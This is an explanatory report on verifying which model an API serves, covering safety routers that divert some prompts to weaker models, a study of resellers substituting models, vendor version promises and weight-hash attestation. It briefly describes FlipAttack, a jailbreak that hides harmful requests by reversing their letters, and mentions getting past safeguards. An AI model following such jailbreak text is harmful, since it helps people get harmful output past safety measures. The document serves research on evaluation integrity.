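A model name served through a router refers to a mixture of models, much like an endpoint that sends part of its traffic to an altered copy. The router determines each model's share for each prompt, so changing the router can change the mixture even if all the weights stay the same. The developer's test results may describe one of the models or the whole mixture, and a customer has to know which.

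Routing by subject can also mislead a fingerprinting test. Requests for a random number or a favourite colour are harmless, so a safeguard would normally pass them to the strong model, and the test would confirm that model's identity. A question about viruses might go to a weaker model instead. To find out, the checker has to test with prompts about viruses, and it is hard to tell a weaker model's answer from a cautious answer from the strong model.

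Outside tests of dangerous skills have the same problem. If an outsider tests Claude Fable 5 on hacking tasks and it does badly, the strong model may lack the skill, or the weaker model may have answered. The low score would accurately reflect what ordinary customers can get, but it wouldn't show that the strong model lacks the skill, which would matter if someone stole its weights or got past the safeguard.

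Wrongly diverting harmless questions to a weaker model lowers ordinary scores only slightly. Suppose the strong model gets 90% on a biology exam, the weaker one gets 70%, and the safeguard diverts a tenth of the harmless questions. The combined score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%. On an exam of 500 questions, chance could explain a gap of two points. A visible notice on each diverted reply would be far more useful to a researcher than any statistical test, provided the notice is complete.

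### Companies that resell closed models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their APIs everywhere, and many students and researchers find the prices high. Unofficial resellers offer another way to get access. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs. A shadow API sells access under its own credentials, gets around regional restrictions and does not document where it sends requests. OpenRouter doesn't meet this definition because it discloses where it sends requests.

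The researchers began with papers accepted at two major conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects whose code called a language-model API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched other public code for the addresses of those APIs and found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up the study.

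From September to December 2025, the researchers tested three of the services, which they label A, E and H, on eight models each. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a chosen set of questions and finds the model in its database whose replies are most similar. The table lists the closest match wherever it differed from the model the reseller claimed.

| Claimed model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
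|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | As claimed | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As claimed |
| GPT-5 mini | As claimed | As claimed | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As claimed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As claimed | As claimed | As claimed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As claimed | As claimed | As claimed |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | As claimed | Gemma 2 9B |
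| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As claimed | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed LLMmap's test. Another three matched the right model, but their replies were unusually far from the official API's. Chance can't explain this many failures, because LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints serving the advertised model in a trial where the researchers knew which model was running. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one endpoint in 24.

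A mismatch with the claimed model is more reliable evidence than the name of the closest match in the database. GLM-4-9B is a small open-weight model, yet the two "GPT-5" endpoints that resembled it scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved 3.33% of those problems in the researchers' own test, so a model like GLM-4-9B could not have come so close to GPT-5. The endpoints may have been running a strong model missing from the database, or sending different requests to different models.

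Four of the eleven endpoints resembled a larger or newer model from the claimed family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. This would normally cost the reseller more, so careless routing is a better explanation than fraud. The clearest sign of a cheap substitute is the model service H sold as GPT-4o mini, which resembled Qwen2.5-7B and cost 9% more than the official price.

All three resold copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint but answered poorly. They averaged 36.95% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, against 83.82% for the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or cut back the model's reasoning. Each copy agreed with the official API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions. With figures this close, the resellers may also have bought access from the same supplier, or some feature of the test may have affected all three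 copies alike.

Service A's copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the fingerprint and passed a two-sample test on the AIME problems, although it scored 40 points below the official API on them. Its replies also varied much less in length than the official ones, which would fit a cap that cut off the reasoning. The two-sample test had missed 18.67% of substitutes in the researchers' trial. Overall, it rejected 40 of the 66 combinations of service, model and benchmark.

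Resold copies scored as safer than the official model in one test and less safe in another. The researchers disguised harmful requests by reversing the letters, a technique called FlipAttack, and rated the replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold copies about 0.67, so a safety researcher using a reseller would have reported Google's model as safer than it was. Under a different attack, one resold copy of GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 and the official API scored 0.02, though both figures are close to zero.

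The substitution findings cover three services over four months, and don't show how common substitution is among the other 14. They do give researchers who used a shadow API a reason to rerun their experiments.

### Why a reseller is easier to check than the developer

A reseller of GPT-5 claims to pass requests to OpenAI's GPT-5 service. Anyone with an OpenAI account can use that service, so the checker can send the same prompts to both and compare the replies without needing the weights. In terms of the earlier definition, *M\** is now the official API.

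Outsiders can test a reseller by comparing it with the official API, but they have no reference for testing the official API itself. It should serve the checkpoint that the developer tested months earlier, and only the developer can run that checkpoint. A reseller that passes every test is therefore only shown to behave like the official API. If OpenAI served something other than the model it evaluated, a faithful reseller would serve that other model too.

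The official API used as the reference can also change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers may tune closed models without disclosing it. If a checker sampled the official API in September and the reseller in November, an honest reseller could fail because OpenAI had updated the model in between. Alternating requests between the two APIs over the same hours avoids most of this problem. Zhang and colleagues also recommend mixing a few test questions into ordinary work every day or every few thousand requests, since a reseller can switch suppliers overnight.

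Some resellers now display badges for passing verification, and some websites now test endpoints automatically. A badge that a reseller awards itself is weak evidence. An outside test of the reseller is stronger evidence, but it can't confirm that the official API serves the weights that were evaluated.

### What developers promise about versions

Customers of the official API depend on the developer's promises. In 2025 documentation, Anthropic stated that snapshots with the same date are identical on every platform and do not change, while OpenAI described snapshots as a way to keep a model's behaviour consistent. Anthropic also promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. After the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, even when it expected them to be subtle.

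These promises mostly concern names and weights. Anthropic could keep its promise about snapshots throughout August 2025 while its servers garbled replies, because the weights had not changed. Its April 2026 statement that "we never intentionally degrade our models" also covers serving, but it doesn't rule out accidents, such as the 2025 bugs, or deliberate product changes that turn out badly, such as the 2026 change to Claude Code's reasoning effort. Neither promise commits Anthropic to serving the checkpoint behind a particular safety result.

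Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations with their list of security goals and found that none covers service integrity from the customer's side. Researchers have also neglected it. In the 120 studies Zhou's team reviewed, service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together made up 13.3% of the work, compared with 44.2% for attacks on and defences of the model's behaviour.

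A developer could make its promise easier to enforce by publishing the hash of the evaluated weights next to the results and stating that a given snapshot uses those weights. Outsiders couldn't check the hash, but an auditor, regulator or court with access to the weights could recompute it. The developer also couldn't change its claim later without being noticed. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so the weights needed for such a check should still be available in its case.

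### Would private inference identify the model?

OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and replies stay encrypted except inside attested hardware that even OpenAI's engineers can't look into. The service has no date for general release. It would protect patient records that a hospital sends to a model, but the hospital could confirm which model read them only if the attestation also covered the weights.

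OpenAI has so far presented confidential computing and attestation as privacy measures. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, says their guarantees are about "how data is accessed and processed". OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a related system that looks for misuse across several conversations while keeping the promise not to retain customers' prompts. A service could keep both guarantees while running a different checkpoint from the one in the safety report.

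Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the protected machine starts a program called a loader. The weights are stored encrypted, and a separate key service releases the key only after checking the machine's attestation. The loader then decrypts the weights and runs the model. The loader contains no secrets and is not specific to any model, so it can run many different ones. If the attestation covers only the program, it will be identical whether the machine loads the evaluated checkpoint, a later one or a much smaller model.

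The design also requires that the model owner be able to confirm that only an authorised program receives the weights, but it makes verifying the program optional for the customer. If the customer doesn't verify it, the data may still be private, but the customer has to take the model owner's word for it. Verification shows the customer that a genuine inference program is handling the data and lets them examine what the program does with it, but it does not identify the weights.

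Adding the missing step would take only a small technical change. The loader could add a hash of the decrypted weights to the signed statement, and the developer would publish the same hash with its test results. A customer could then compare the two hashes without learning anything useful about the weights. The developer would have to publish a separate hash for each hardware format and each model behind a router.

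A cryptographic proof would show directly that a reply came from the model the developer committed to. FlashProve needs less than 100 times the normal GPU time, so MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* is too pessimistic in dismissing such proofs as slowing inference by several orders of magnitude. Anthropic could use FlashProve to prove that a small sample of Claude's replies came from the committed model, but has so far demonstrated it only on an open-weight model.
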